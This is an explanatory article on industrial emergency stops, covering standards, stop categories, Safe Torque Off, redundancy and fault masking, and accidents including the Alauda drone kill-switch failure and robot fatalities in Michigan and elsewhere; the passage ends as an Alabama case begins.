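# Emergency stops on autonomous machines: how they work, where they have failed, and what this means for stopping software AI agents

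## What is an emergency stop, and how does it differ from other ways of stopping a machine?

An emergency stop, or e-stop, is a control that lets a person halt a machine with one deliberate action when something has gone wrong. On a factory floor, it is usually a red, mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. Machines also stop when a cycle ends, a gate opens, a sensor detects a person, an operator lets go of a handle, or a radio link drops. These stops differ in what starts them, what happens to the power, and what must happen before the machine may move again.

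Industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones all have some of these controls, and accident reports, surveys and tests give a partial view of how well they work. People have recently begun to ask the same question about software AI agents, which are AI models that act through connected programs and accounts. The red button on a machine has a more specific and limited function than people tend to picture when they talk about an "off switch" for such an agent.

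### The definition in ISO 13850

Machine builders mostly work from one definition. It comes from ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), a standard that engineers know by its number, ISO 13850. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies.) ISO defines the e-stop as a function that a single human action starts, and that serves to avert or reduce hazards to people, damage to the machine or damage to the work in progress. Further requirements fill this in:

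- The e-stop works at all times and overrides every other function in every operating mode. It may not impair other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.
- It latches. The stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and until then no start command has any effect on the operations it halted.
- The reset is a deliberate act on the e-stop device itself, such as unlatching the button. It permits a restart but does not cause one.
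- The designer must arrange the stop so that nobody has to weigh its consequences before pressing.

The last requirement means that designers have to work out beforehand what a sudden halt will do to the load, the tool and nearby machines, so that a frightened person at the button does not have to. That problem is solvable for a press but may not be solvable for a car in traffic or an aircraft in flight. ISO exempts any machine on which an e-stop would not reduce the risk.

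ISO notes that some equipment, such as brakes or the magnetic chucks that grip a workpiece, may have to keep running during an emergency stop. By default one button covers the whole machine, but ISO allows smaller zones where stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production needlessly, provided that people can tell what each button stops. Pressing a button on a production line may therefore stop one machine and leave the next one running.

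The *Safety manual for robot* (2020) from the robot maker ABB tells users to inspect the machine and find out why someone pressed the emergency stop button before they release it. Restarting the robot then takes a further command.

### A backup for guards

ISO calls the e-stop a complementary protective measure and forbids designers to use it in place of safeguards such as fences, interlocked gates and light curtains. This is probably because an e-stop helps only after someone has seen the danger, reached the button and pressed it, and by then the machine may already have hit someone. A fence protects workers even when they haven't noticed the danger.

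The reliability that standards committees ask for follows the same ranking. Engineers grade a safety function by its performance level (PL), on a scale from a to e set out in a companion standard, ISO 13849-1. PL c means one to three dangerous failures per million hours, or on average one every 38 to 114 years for a machine that runs continuously. PL d means 0.1 to one per million hours, or on average one every 114 to 1,140 years for the same machine.

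A safeguard, such as a gate switch or a light curtain, triggers a protective stop, which may clear itself when the cause goes away. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the ISO standard for robots, sets a default performance level (PL) of c for an e-stop and d for a protective stop, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. So on a robot cell built to the defaults, the light curtain's stop has to be more dependable than the e-stop. This is reasonable because the e-stop is a backup rather than the main protection. The 2011 edition asked for PL d in almost all cases, and designers may still depart from the new defaults after a fuller risk assessment.

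An e-stop also differs from a lockout, in which workers are supposed to isolate a machine from its energy sources before maintenance and fix a lock and a tag to the isolating switch so that nobody else can turn it back on. Anyone who walks past can release a latched e-stop button, and ISO states that the e-stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual from the US workplace-safety regulator, describes the kind of accident that lockout is meant to prevent. A worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand.

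### Stop categories and Safe Torque Off

What happens to the power is a separate question from who or what started the stop. The electrical standard for machines, IEC 60204-1, comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and sorts stops into three categories. The standard for motor drives, the electronics that feed a motor, has a matching function for each. Fenion, in *Safe motion standard EN 61800-5-2*, pairs them off and gives typical uses:

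| Stop category | What happens to the power | Matching drive function | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once; the motor coasts | Safe Torque Off (STO) | Conveyors |
| 1 | On while the motor brakes, then cut | Safe Stop 1 (SS1) | Presses, loads with large inertia |
| 2 | On while the motor brakes, and afterwards to hold position | Safe Stop 2 (SS2) | Vertical axes, machines that must stay synchronised |

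Safe Torque Off (STO) stops the motor from producing torque, but it does not brake the motor or isolate the drive from the mains. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes STO as a way to prevent an unintended start, not to stop a motor. A motor that is already turning coasts until friction or the load brings it to rest, and a hanging load can fall unless a separate brake holds it. Coasting to a stop after power to the motor is cut often takes considerably longer than a braked stop, according to Fenion.

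JVL's *Emergency stop considerations* reports that the European edition of IEC 60204-1 requires an e-stop to be category 0 or category 1, chosen based on a risk assessment. A category 2 stop, which leaves the motors powered after the machine has stopped, does not qualify.

Category 2 is useful where people and robots take turns in the same space. In the version OSHA describes, the robot halts when sensors detect a person, then stays powered but still while the control system monitors its position. Any movement during this time triggers an immediate stop. Once the sensors detect that nobody is left in the space, the robot may resume without a manual restart. This saves time and reduces wear on the switchgear.

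STO does not necessarily latch, either. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safe Torque Off function* warns that, depending on the settings, the drive may restart automatically as soon as its STO inputs receive a valid signal again. The latching then has to come from the button and the circuit behind it, so a drive with STO is only one component of an e-stop.

An emergency stop and a protective stop may look the same to an onlooker, because both halt the robot's arm. ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of the manual for one of its robot controllers, lists separate inputs for the two, and both kinds of input trigger a category 0 or category 1 stop. The two stops differ in what it takes to set the arm moving again.

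### A stop that cleared itself

On 9 December 2015, a 45-year-old dock coordinator died in the warehouse of a water-bottling plant in Washington State. The plant moved its pallets with laser-guided vehicles, driverless forklifts that navigate by lasers and reflectors. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a report by the state's Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) programme, describes what happened.

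When a vehicle's sensors detected an obstacle, the vehicle halted and sounded an alarm, then resumed as soon as the obstacle was gone. The manufacturer's manual therefore required workers to set the e-stop, which kept the vehicle still until someone reset it by hand, before they removed anything. Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks, and other employees said these strips frequently set off the alarms. Investigators believe that the man bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the sensors' field, to pull a strip away, and that he had not set the e-stop. Once the strip was gone, the vehicle resumed its task and the forks came down on him.

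FACE cites no witness to the moment itself. A colleague who had heard noises over the radio looked into the warehouse and saw the man slumped over the vehicle. The vehicle then started to move again, and the colleague ran to it and set the e-stop. FACE marks its account as preliminary, so the exact sequence is an inference, but it is plausible because the colleague saw the vehicle start up with the injured man on it.

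The vehicle had halted in a protective stop, which ended when its cause went away, as its designers intended. The man needed a latched stop, which would have held until someone reset it. To somebody standing next to the forks, the two stops would have looked much the same, apart from the alarm.

The manual's procedure is hard to reconcile with ISO 13850, which treats the e-stop as a backup for emergencies and rules it out as protection against unexpected start-up. The manual made it the routine protection against unexpected start-up when dealing with a recurring nuisance. The accident can also be attributed to a worker skipping a step, and FACE's recommendations lean towards training, refresher courses and spot checks. The vehicle bore signs warning people not to stand beneath the forks, and state rules require employers to keep workers out from under them. But if the vehicle had waited for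 a manual restart after every obstacle, safety would not have depended on a worker remembering to press the e-stop.

Similar accidents have happened to other workers. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then signalled a clear path, and the robot resumed its programme and struck the worker. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) reports a related injury with a remote-controlled demolition machine. Its operator went to move a power cable without setting the e-stop, bumped the remote control at his waist against the machine, and was pinned against a wall.

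### Stops that need no decision

An e-stop depends on a person who decides to press it. Other controls halt the machine, or change what it is doing, when a person or a signal goes missing:

- A dead-man switch stops the machine when the operator ceases to hold it or respond to it. Some forklifts have a version in the seat, which blocks movement unless the driver is sitting properly at the controls. Washington State FACE Program recommended that employers consider one after a forklift mast crushed a 61-year-old longshore worker in 2012.
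- An enabling device is a hand-held dead-man switch for people who work within reach of a live robot, for instance to program it. OSHA describes the usual design as having three positions: the robot can move only while the worker holds the middle one, and both letting go and squeezing harder stop it. A startled hand may do either.
- A heartbeat is a message that one device sends to another at regular intervals. If the messages cease, the receiver stops.
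- The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a self-driving vehicle has to reach when it cannot continue its trip, for example at the side of the road.
- A lost-link procedure is what a drone does by itself when its radio connection to the pilot fails. It may circle, fly home or land.

Most of these controls use the fail-safe principle, which engineers also call "de-energise to stop". They are designed so that a broken wire, lost power or a lost signal stops the machine. Fenion gives the example of a safety brake, which an electric current holds open against a spring. If the current fails for any reason, the spring closes the brake.

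The principle assumes that stopping puts the machine in a safe state, where it can do no further harm. This is usually true of a hoist with a spring brake. But a drone that cut its motors whenever it lost its radio link would fall, so a lost-link procedure gives the drone a flight plan to follow instead.

### From train brakes to drive electronics

The best-known early use of the fail-safe principle was on railways. In George Westinghouse's automatic air brake of 1872, air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off. Losing pressure applies them, so a burst hose or a parted coupling stops the train. The opposite arrangement contributed to an accident near Armagh in Ireland in 1889. The crew of an excursion train that had stalled on a hill uncoupled the rear carriages, whose brakes worked only while the locomotive supplied them with vacuum. The carriages ran back down the hill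 into the next train, and about 80 people died. Parliament made automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains the same year. Dead-man handles spread with electric trams and trains, where a driver often worked alone in the cab with nobody to take over.

Factory e-stops got a common European specification a century later, with EN 418 in 1992. Schneider Electric lists ISO 13850 as the replacement for EN 418. The first edition of ISO 13850, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), and the second, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), both had "Emergency stop" in the title. The third edition, in 2015, changed this to "Emergency stop function", which fits because the standard covers everything from the button to the machine's standstill.

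Over the same years, the stopping function moved from external contactors into the drive itself. Machines had traditionally used contactors, heavy-duty relays in the power line, to cut the motor's supply. The manual section *The Safe torque off function* cites the 2007 European and 2016 international editions of the drive standard. According to Schneider Electric, a drive with safe torque off (STO) can make a category 0 stop without external contactors, at lower cost and with a shorter response time.

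As of December 2026, the 2015 edition of ISO 13850 is current, though a periodic review began in October 2025. IEC (2026) sells the 2016 edition of the electrical standard, IEC 60204-1, with a 2021 amendment. The seventh edition, IEC's *Safety of machinery*, exists only as a draft, which cleared its committee stage in February 2026.

The newest of these standards, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), is the first part of ISO 10218. It replaced the 2011 edition in February 2025 and has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. The normal stop is for routine occasions such as the end of a shift. IBF Solutions says the committee also wanted it to reduce misuse of the e-stop, which suggests that people had been using the red button as an ordinary off switch. The European Union listed both parts of the standard in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows them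 is now presumed to comply with the legal safety requirements they cover.

### What the accident record leaves out

Much of the evidence on how stops perform comes from accident investigations, which begin only after something has gone wrong. FACE investigated the bottling plant because a man had died there, and his colleague's use of the e-stop is on record only because it came too late. If the man had set the e-stop, pulled the plastic free and reset the vehicle, nobody would have written a report.

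Even failures are hard to count. Schoonover and colleagues note that injury statistics have no standard code for robots and do not describe in detail how an accident unfolded. Washington's investigators search injury data for keywords and read field inspectors' reports to find cases, but they will miss some.

No reliable overall failure rate for e-stops exists, because records of failed stops are incomplete and nobody tracks how often people needed one. Performance levels can't replace that rate, because engineers calculate them from component data and circuit layout without considering whether a person could reach the button or knew that the machine was only in a protective stop.

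OSHA's manual comes closest to describing a general pattern in its summary of studies from Sweden and Japan. Many robot accidents in those countries happened outside normal operation, during programming, testing, repair or adjustment, when people can be within the robot's reach. The summary doesn't include how many hours people spent on such work or how often a stop protected them.

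## How does a stop command reach the motor, and where does that path break?

An e-stop button usually stops a motor through other devices rather than cutting its supply directly. On a machine with an electronic drive, pressing the button opens a pair of contacts. A safety relay responds by switching off the drive's safe torque off (STO) inputs, and the drive then stops producing the pulses that turn the motor. Any of these parts can fail, and some failures stay hidden until somebody needs to stop the machine.

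SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety concept* describes this path for one of the company's drives. When someone presses a latching e-stop button, an external safety relay or safety controller switches off the 24-volt signal to the drive's STO input, and circuits inside the drive block the pulses. A safety relay handles a few buttons or gates, while a safety controller is a small computer that handles many and can apply different rules to different parts of a machine.

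### From the button to the safety relay

The contacts in an e-stop button are "normally closed", which means that current flows through them until someone presses the button and forces them apart. According to IDEC's *What is an emergency stop switch?*, a guide from a switch manufacturer, safety standards require this fail-safe arrangement. A broken wire also interrupts the current and stops the machine, so somebody will find the fault. If the contacts were normally open, no current would flow until an emergency, and a circuit with a broken wire would look the same as a healthy one.

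Other faults keep current flowing after someone presses the button. A contact may stick, or damaged insulation may let current bypass it. Designers therefore usually give the button two contacts, each with its own circuit, or channel. Pro-face documents a typical button of this kind, in which both signals are 1 while the button is out and change to 0 when someone presses it.

The safety relay compares the two channels. If either drops to 0, the relay stops the machine, so a single stuck contact does not prevent the stop. If the other channel is still at 1 after a short delay, the relay also blocks the restart, because the two contacts should have opened together. Without this discrepancy check, a machine with one stuck contact could run for years with no backup, because it would still stop normally.

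On machines without STO, the relay releases contactors in the motor's power line. A surge of current can melt the surfaces of a contactor's contacts and weld them together, so that the contactor can no longer cut power to the motor. Designers usually guard against this by putting two contactors in series, so that either can cut the power, and fitting each with a monitoring contact that is mechanically linked to its main contacts. If a main contact has welded, the monitoring contact cannot return to its resting position, and the relay prevents the next start.

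*Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance's research institute, warns that older electronic drives may draw a very high current each time a contactor reconnects them to the mains. This current can wear the contacts prematurely, and the damage may go unnoticed in an unsuitable circuit. Cutting the mains also empties the drive's internal energy store, which has to recharge before the motor can move again. Safe torque off (STO) avoids both problems by leaving the mains connected.

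### How STO blocks the power transistors

The usual drive for a three-phase motor is a frequency inverter. It converts alternating current from the mains into direct current, which a capacitor smooths and stores in a part of the circuit called the DC bus. Six power transistors then switch this current rapidly on and off in a pattern that creates a rotating magnetic field in the motor. A microprocessor generates the pattern and sends it to the transistors through optocouplers, which carry the signal as light across an insulating gap.

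The motor turns only while the transistors switch in the right order. A transistor that fails in the "on" state short-circuits the DC bus, which blows a fuse or destroys more transistors, so the drive stops working rather than starting the motor. Werner and colleagues also rule out electrical interference or faults in the power stage producing, by chance, a switching pattern that turns the motor.

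STO removes the small supply voltage that the optocouplers need, rather than interrupting the heavy current to the motor. The pulses then no longer reach the transistors, even if the microprocessor keeps generating them.

Every inverter has an ordinary "enable" input that stops the pulses, but its signal passes through the microprocessor. A single channel like this can reach performance level (PL) b at most, according to Werner and colleagues, and most machines need a higher level. Drive makers therefore build in two independent ways of blocking the pulses. Current can flow through the motor only if at least one "upper" transistor, on the positive side of the DC bus, and one "lower" transistor, on the negative side, conduct at the same time, so one design blocks the upper and lower transistors separately. The COMBIVERT drive works this way, according to *Safety Function STO*, a section of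 its manual. The drive's STO1 input cuts the supply to the upper optocouplers and STO2 cuts it to the lower ones, so either input alone can remove the torque.

This redundancy covers only the removal of torque. In a category 1 stop, the drive must first brake the motor using its ordinary control and power electronics. Werner and colleagues knew of no inverter drive that duplicated these electronics. In the simplest version of Safe Stop 1, the drive starts braking and STO follows after a fixed delay, but nothing checks the braking in between. If the drive is faulty, the motor may coast or even accelerate during the delay.

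A better version monitors how quickly the motor slows down and triggers Safe Torque Off (STO) as soon as the speed departs from the planned curve. Werner and colleagues call this version essential for sugar centrifuges, because an unbalanced drum, which can weigh tonnes, may break loose if the drive speeds it up instead of braking it. STO does not restore braking, however, so the motor then coasts unless the machine has a separate mechanical brake.

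### What STO leaves live

STO does not isolate the drive from the mains, so the DC bus stays live and the motor's terminals may carry a dangerous voltage. Schneider Electric's *Requirements for Using the Safety-Related Function STO* therefore tells users to disconnect the drive from the mains with a switch that is not part of the STO circuit. An electrician who assumes that pressing the e-stop button has cut all power to the cabinet could be electrocuted.

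The labels on machines add to this risk. Since 2005, the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 has distinguished "emergency stop", which halts movement, from "emergency off", which disconnects the electricity. Werner and colleagues found that industry had not universally adopted the distinction, and that many controls described as "emergency off" only stop the movement.

With STO active, a motor can also jerk if two particular transistors fail at the same moment. The jerk can be as large as 180 degrees divided by the motor's number of pole pairs (pairs of magnetic poles). Schneider Electric gives the maximum as 60 degrees for a motor with three pole pairs and 45 degrees for one with four. The jerk cannot turn into continuous rotation, and on most machines it probably does no harm. But Werner and colleagues cite milling machines on which a worker clamps the cutting tool by hand, where even a small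 movement could injure fingers. Such a machine may also need a mechanical brake.

### When both channels fail together

Two channels make a stop much more dependable if their failures are independent. Suppose that each channel has a probability of 0.001 of being out of order when someone presses the button. If the failures are independent, the probability that both are out of order is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

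Now suppose that 2% of the failures have a cause that disables both channels at once. These common-cause failures contribute

0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000.

Common-cause failures contribute twenty times as much as independent double failures. The second channel therefore makes the stop nearly 50 times as dependable as it would be with one channel, rather than the 1,000 times that simple multiplication gives. Better components also help less than one might expect. If each channel became ten times more reliable, independent double failures would become 100 times rarer but common-cause failures only ten times rarer, so common-cause failures would outnumber independent ones by 200 to one.

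The 2% is an assumption for this example. The real share varies by installation and depends on what the two channels have in common, such as a cable, a power supply, a housing or a design error.

Safe torque off (STO) acts when the voltage on its inputs disappears, so a wiring fault that keeps the voltage on can disable it. Schneider Electric warns that if an unprotected cable is damaged, both signal wires may come into contact with an outside voltage. The drive then receives a valid "run" signal on both channels whatever the relay does, and STO no longer works. A discrepancy check that only compares the channels cannot find this fault, because the channels agree. Schneider Electric tells installers to use a shielded cable, connect one end of the shield to earth and carry no other signals in the same cable. More elaborate safety relays send different test pulses down each channel, so that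 a connection between the wires or to an outside supply disturbs the pattern.

### Faults that series wiring hides

To save wiring and inputs, machine builders often connect several switches in series to one safety relay. Opening any of them still interrupts the circuit, but wiring them in series can defeat the discrepancy check, as ISO explained in a 2015 technical report, ISO/TR 24119.

Take a machine with three guard doors, each of which has a switch with two contacts. One contact on door 1 has failed and no longer opens. The trouble then develops in steps:

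1. A worker opens door 1. One channel drops to 0 and the other stays at 1. The machine stops, and the relay correctly blocks the restart.
2. The worker closes door 1, cannot restart the machine and goes looking for the cause. While doing so, the worker opens and closes door 2, whose switch is healthy.
3. Both channels drop to 0 and return to 1 together, as they should. This clears the fault from the relay, and the machine starts again with the bad contact still in place.
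4. Months later, the lever of the switch on door 1 breaks, so the remaining contact no longer opens either. Someone opens the door, and the machine keeps running.

ISO calls this fault masking. It can also happen without any warning. If another door is open when the worker opens door 1, both channels are already at 0, so the discrepancy never appears. Altech, which sells self-checking switches as a remedy, describes the same progression from a cleared fault to a double fault.

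ISO therefore limits how much diagnostic coverage designers can claim for the relay's checks. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the checks detect. If nobody opens any guard more than once an hour, a chain of two to four guards may count as having medium coverage (90% to 99%), a chain of five to 30 as having low coverage, and a longer chain as having none. This simplified method gives no credit to a chain with two or more frequently opened guards, or to one where people will foreseeably have several guards open at once. Designers cannot claim more than PL d for any series circuit of this kind.

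A standards committee estimated these limits for guard switches; they are not measured failure rates. The same wiring logic applies to a row of e-stop buttons, although people press those far less often than they open doors. Masking might be most likely during a routine inspection, when someone pressing and resetting each button in turn could clear a fault at the first button by pressing the second.

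### How often to test

Some failures show themselves only when someone uses the stop or tests it. The time between tests then determines how long the machine may run without protection. Suppose that a single channel develops hidden failures at a rate of 0.000001 per hour, or about one every 114 years. A failure occurs on average halfway between two tests, so the average unavailability, the share of the time for which the channel is out of order, is roughly the failure rate multiplied by half the test interval. For a yearly test, this is

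0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0044.

| Time between tests | Average unavailability | Average time out of order per year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.0044 | 38 hours |
| Three months | 0.0011 | 10 hours |
| One day | 0.000012 | 6 minutes |

The component is the same in every row. With yearly testing, someone who presses the button at a random moment has about a one in 230 chance of finding that it has failed, compared with about one in 83,000 with daily testing. The calculation assumes that the test finds every failure and that someone repairs it at once.

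Some redundant parts can be tested only by interrupting the machine's work, and the standard for drives sets maximum intervals between these tests. According to Werner and colleagues, one test a year is acceptable for PL d. For PL e, the highest level, the interval is three months or one day, depending on how the circuit handles accumulated faults. They add that the tests must not depend on workers remembering them. The control system should at least demand the test when it is due, and block the machine if nobody carries it out.

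Ordinary use can also test the shut-off path. If that path stops the motor at the end of each job, a defect will show up as a machine that fails to stop properly. But Werner and colleagues point out that if the controller also sets the speed to zero at the same moment, the motor stops anyway and the defect stays hidden.

### Recalled buttons

Recalls show some of the ways an e-stop button, the first link in the path, can fail. *Important Notification*, a recall notice posted on an electricians' forum by December 2001, concerned 22 mm Telemecanique Harmony e-stop heads. Extreme force on the button could detach the contact blocks behind it, and the next press would then not cut the circuit. The manufacturer considered the risk of injury low but recalled all the affected heads, including those already installed, and asked users to inspect their buttons at once.

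Normally closed contacts don't protect against this failure, because a detached contact block stays closed. Current continues to flow and the machine runs normally. If both channels' contacts detach from the same button, both channels stay at 1 and the discrepancy check detects no fault. This is another common-cause failure, because the two channels share a mechanical part.

Drives & Controls' *A low-cost cure for e-stop flaw* reports that operators usually get no warning when a contact block separates, because they cannot see it, and that routine maintenance can also cause the damage. The article describes how Rockwell Automation, a maker of industrial controls, added an extra contact in series that closes only while the block is correctly in place. If the block comes off, this contact opens and interrupts the circuit, making the failure obvious. The improved block had a UK list price of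 £3.80.

In a more recent notice, *Safety warning / voluntary acceptance of returned goods* (2016), the Swiss manufacturer EAO warned that some Series 04 e-stop actuators made between February and April 2016 might not bring the connected machine to a safe condition when pressed. The actuator is the part of the switch that a person presses. EAO told customers to stop using the equipment until they had checked the date codes, and offered free replacements. It did not explain how the actuators could fail.

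The latch can fail as well. Drives & Controls' *E-stop recall prompts a safety warning* describes the recall of a push-pull button whose latching function had failed, which could have allowed machinery to restart while people were in a dangerous area. A Siemens product manager gave the warning and blamed manufacturers for not complying with EN 418, the e-stop standard at the time. Siemens also sells e-stop buttons, so it had a commercial reason to raise the matter.

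These notices show that certified-looking buttons from large manufacturers can fail without their users noticing. Neither Telemecanique nor EAO said how many buttons had failed, so we can't tell from the notices how often this happens.

### The Alauda Airspeeder

On 4 July 2019, the pilot of a 95 kg drone lost control of it during a demonstration at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England, and its kill switch had no effect. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes almost every part of the stop circuit.

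Alauda, an Australian company, built and operated the Airspeeder, a three-metre, four-propeller scale model of a planned crewed racing aircraft. About 200 guests were watching, most from a roof terrace. The drone had no satellite positioning and could not return home by itself. If it lost the pilot's signal, it would level off and hold its last throttle setting, so the kill switch was the only way to bring it down before its battery ran out.

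The kill switch had its own battery and radio frequency. On the ground, a transmitter with exposed electronics hung from a laptop on a USB cable, and a crew member had to type a command to activate it. On the drone, a receiver would then open a relay in the flight controller's power supply, and the motors would stop. The radio link was one-way, so if it failed during the flight, the crew would not find out until they tried to use it.

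The relay was also "normally closed", like the contacts in an e-stop button. Pressing the button forces its contacts open without electricity, but the Airspeeder's relay needed power to open. A flat battery, a loose wire or a lost signal therefore left the motors running, contrary to the fail-safe principle.

About 65 seconds after take-off, the drone levelled off without a command. The pilot realised he had lost control and told the colleague beside him, who tried to activate the kill switch. The drone began to climb instead, and the pilot told the guests to take cover. It climbed for more than four minutes to about 8,000 ft, entering airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. Then its battery ran down and it fell into a field, 40 m from occupied houses. Nobody was hurt. The AAIB calculated that the drone hit the ground with 24,800 joules of energy. European rules bar people from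 intentionally flying small drones over bystanders if the drones can deliver more than 80 joules.

Alauda had wired the relay so that the flight controller would keep working if the kill switch failed. It also preferred that a drone that lost its signal keep flying level, giving the pilot a chance to regain control, rather than fall. This reasoning makes some sense, since a false activation would have destroyed the aircraft and might have endangered anyone underneath.

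The AAIB rejected the reasoning for this flight because the display area was supposed to be clear of people, so a crash there was more acceptable than letting such a large drone fly away near a town and a public event. If the relay had been normally open, the drone would have come down as soon as the kill switch lost power. As built, operators would notice a kill switch failure only in an emergency. The AAIB also thought it would have been safer to cut the motors automatically when the pilot's signal disappeared.

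The crew had tested the kill switch on the ground at close range before take-off, and it worked. The day before, they had carried the drone's control box to the edges of the flying area to check the pilot's signal, but they did not check the kill switch's signal this way. They also did not test the box inside the drone, where the aluminium frame might have weakened reception. Alauda had stated in its safety documents that every spotter would have a kill switch, but the crew had only one on the day.

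The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, had also relied on the untested kill switch. It knew that the drone was simple and that a single failure could disable it, and it sized the safety area assuming the kill switch would bring the drone down inside that area. It approved the flights without inspecting the aircraft. Alauda's own risk assessment listed the kill switch as protection against a lost radio link, but did not consider what would happen if the kill switch failed too.

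The AAIB never established exactly why the drone went out of control. It concluded that the pilot's link had failed, probably because of radio interference or a fault in the onboard control system, but the drone carried no flight recorder. The cause of the kill switch's failure is also unknown. After the crash, investigators found its relay and a power lead detached from the circuit board. The switch worked every time once they reattached these parts, which may have come off in flight or on impact.

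The two systems had separate batteries and frequencies, but they were not fully independent. They shared one box, which had been through a hard landing in another aircraft the previous day, and Alauda moved it to the accident aircraft without inspecting it in detail. A specialist found that the circuit boards of both systems failed every class of the relevant workmanship standard. Alauda had not tested them for vibration either. A common cause is therefore plausible, though investigators could not confirm one from the wreckage.

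Alauda's account of the kill switch changed. In August 2019, it told the CAA that the crew had chosen not to activate the switch because the drone had veered over the crowd. The chief pilot later confirmed a different sequence of events, and Alauda could not say where the earlier version had come from. In its own investigation report, sent to the AAIB in 2020, Alauda acknowledged that the kill switch "was not robust in nature" and had not activated.

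The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch made 15 safety recommendations, including that the Civil Aviation Authority review radio surveys from operators whose safety systems depend on a radio link, and that it examine any unfamiliar drone and watch a test flight before authorising its use.

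## Can the person who sees the danger reach a stop?

An e-stop does nothing until somebody presses it, however good its wiring is. Yuvin Chinniah of Polytechnique Montréal read 106 official reports on serious and fatal machinery accidents in Quebec between 1990 and 2011 and found none that resulted from a failure of a safety control system. His study appears in the proceedings of the *8th International Conference Safety of Industrial Automated Systems* (2015), published by the German accident insurers (DGUV). Most of the accidents happened where moving parts had no guards or sensors at all, so the result doesn't prove that stop circuits are reliable, but it suggests also examining the people who are supposed to use them.

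Four conditions have to hold before a person who sees the danger can stop the machine:

- A stop is within reach.
- The person recognises it and knows how to use it.
- It controls the machine that is doing the harm.
- The person is willing to use it.

If each condition held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold only about two times in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66). A worker trapped by a machine may not have a free hand, so often a colleague has to meet these conditions, and the colleague first has to notice that something is wrong.

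### The die-casting plant in Michigan

On 21 July 1984, a robot at a die-casting plant in Michigan pinned a 34-year-old worker against a steel pole. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) sent investigators to the plant a month later, and its *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes the accident and the rescue.

The robot was a hydraulic Unimate. It took castings out of a die-casting machine, dipped them in a cooling tank and placed them in a trimming press, in a cycle of 27 steps that lasted about a minute. A safety rail with an interlocked gate stood around it, but the rail had gaps of 32 and 19 inches at the ends. At about 1 p.m., the worker climbed through the rail or walked through a gap. Because he had not opened the gate, the robot kept running. He was carrying an air hose, and several colleagues believed he wanted to clear scrap metal from the floor.

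The back of the robot pinned him against the pole, which the company had installed to keep the arm from swinging into the aisle if the controls failed. The robot stalled against his chest but kept pressing, because its controller was still driving it towards the next point in the programme.

The operator of the neighbouring machine could not see the spot. He heard the air hose hissing steadily for 10 to 15 minutes before he stopped work and went to look. He found the man slumped but upright between the robot and the pole, and ran to get the foreman. When the director of manufacturing arrived, workers were struggling with the robot's teach pendant, the hand-held control for programming it. They gave up on it, and someone fetched a pendant from another robot. The director used it to move the robot off the man, then began CPR. The man died in hospital five days later.

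Etherton and Collins (1990) report in *Working with robots* that he was freed about 30 minutes after the robot trapped him. If the hissing began at about the time the robot pinned him, the rescue took 15 to 20 minutes from when the colleague found him.

These delays probably mattered. The medical examiner gave the cause of death as cerebral necrosis, the death of brain tissue, and found no signs of a crushing injury. The family refused an autopsy, so the evidence is incomplete, but the findings suggest that sustained pressure, rather than the first impact, killed him by starving his brain of oxygen. Someone who reached him in the first few minutes might have saved him if they also knew how to release the pressure, which a stop alone may not do.

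NIOSH does not say whether anyone pressed an e-stop or why the first pendant didn't work. The director succeeded with a different pendant, so the first may have been faulty, or the workers may not have known how to operate it. The plant had only two robots in production, and the victim had finished his one-week robot course three weeks earlier.

NIOSH concluded that the victim's behaviour may have been the major factor, because his trainers and colleagues had warned him not to enter while the robot was running. His behaviour explains how he got into danger, but not why he stayed there for half an hour. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, came closer to addressing this delay. They recommended laying out robot workstations so that co-workers can recognise an emergency, and teaching trainees about the emergency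 stop buttons before they operate the robot.

### What another employer changed

Etherton and Collins also describe a death on 11 October 1986 at a car-parts plant. A robot arm hit a 51-year-old operator in the chest, knocked him onto a conveyor and held him there. He had nine years' experience with the installation. Co-workers who found him went in through the interlocked gate and raised the arm with a teach pendant, but he died.

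Besides closing the gaps in the fence, the employer made four changes that bear on stopping the robot:

- It installed a taut cord in the workstation, which triggers an emergency stop when someone pushes or pulls it.
- It added an e-stop button to the teach pendant.
- It taught the basics of operating the robot to people who worked nearby but did not normally run it.
- It set a time limit for each movement. If the robot stalls or takes too long, the control system removes the drive power automatically.

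Unlike a button, the cord is within reach from anywhere along its length, perhaps even for a person lying on the conveyor. The training is there because the nearest person may never have touched the controls.

The time limit works without a rescuer. The Michigan robot made 27 steps in about a minute, or about one every two seconds. Such a limit would probably have cut its power within seconds of the stall, long before the neighbour went to investigate the hissing.

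### The robot cell at Ajin USA

On 18 June 2016, a robot fatally injured a 20-year-old machine operator at Ajin USA, a car-parts manufacturer in Cusseta, Alabama. The fullest official account is *Secretary of Labor v. Joon, LLC*, a 2023 decision by a judge of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, the US tribunal that hears employers' challenges to safety penalties. The judge relied partly on security camera footage.

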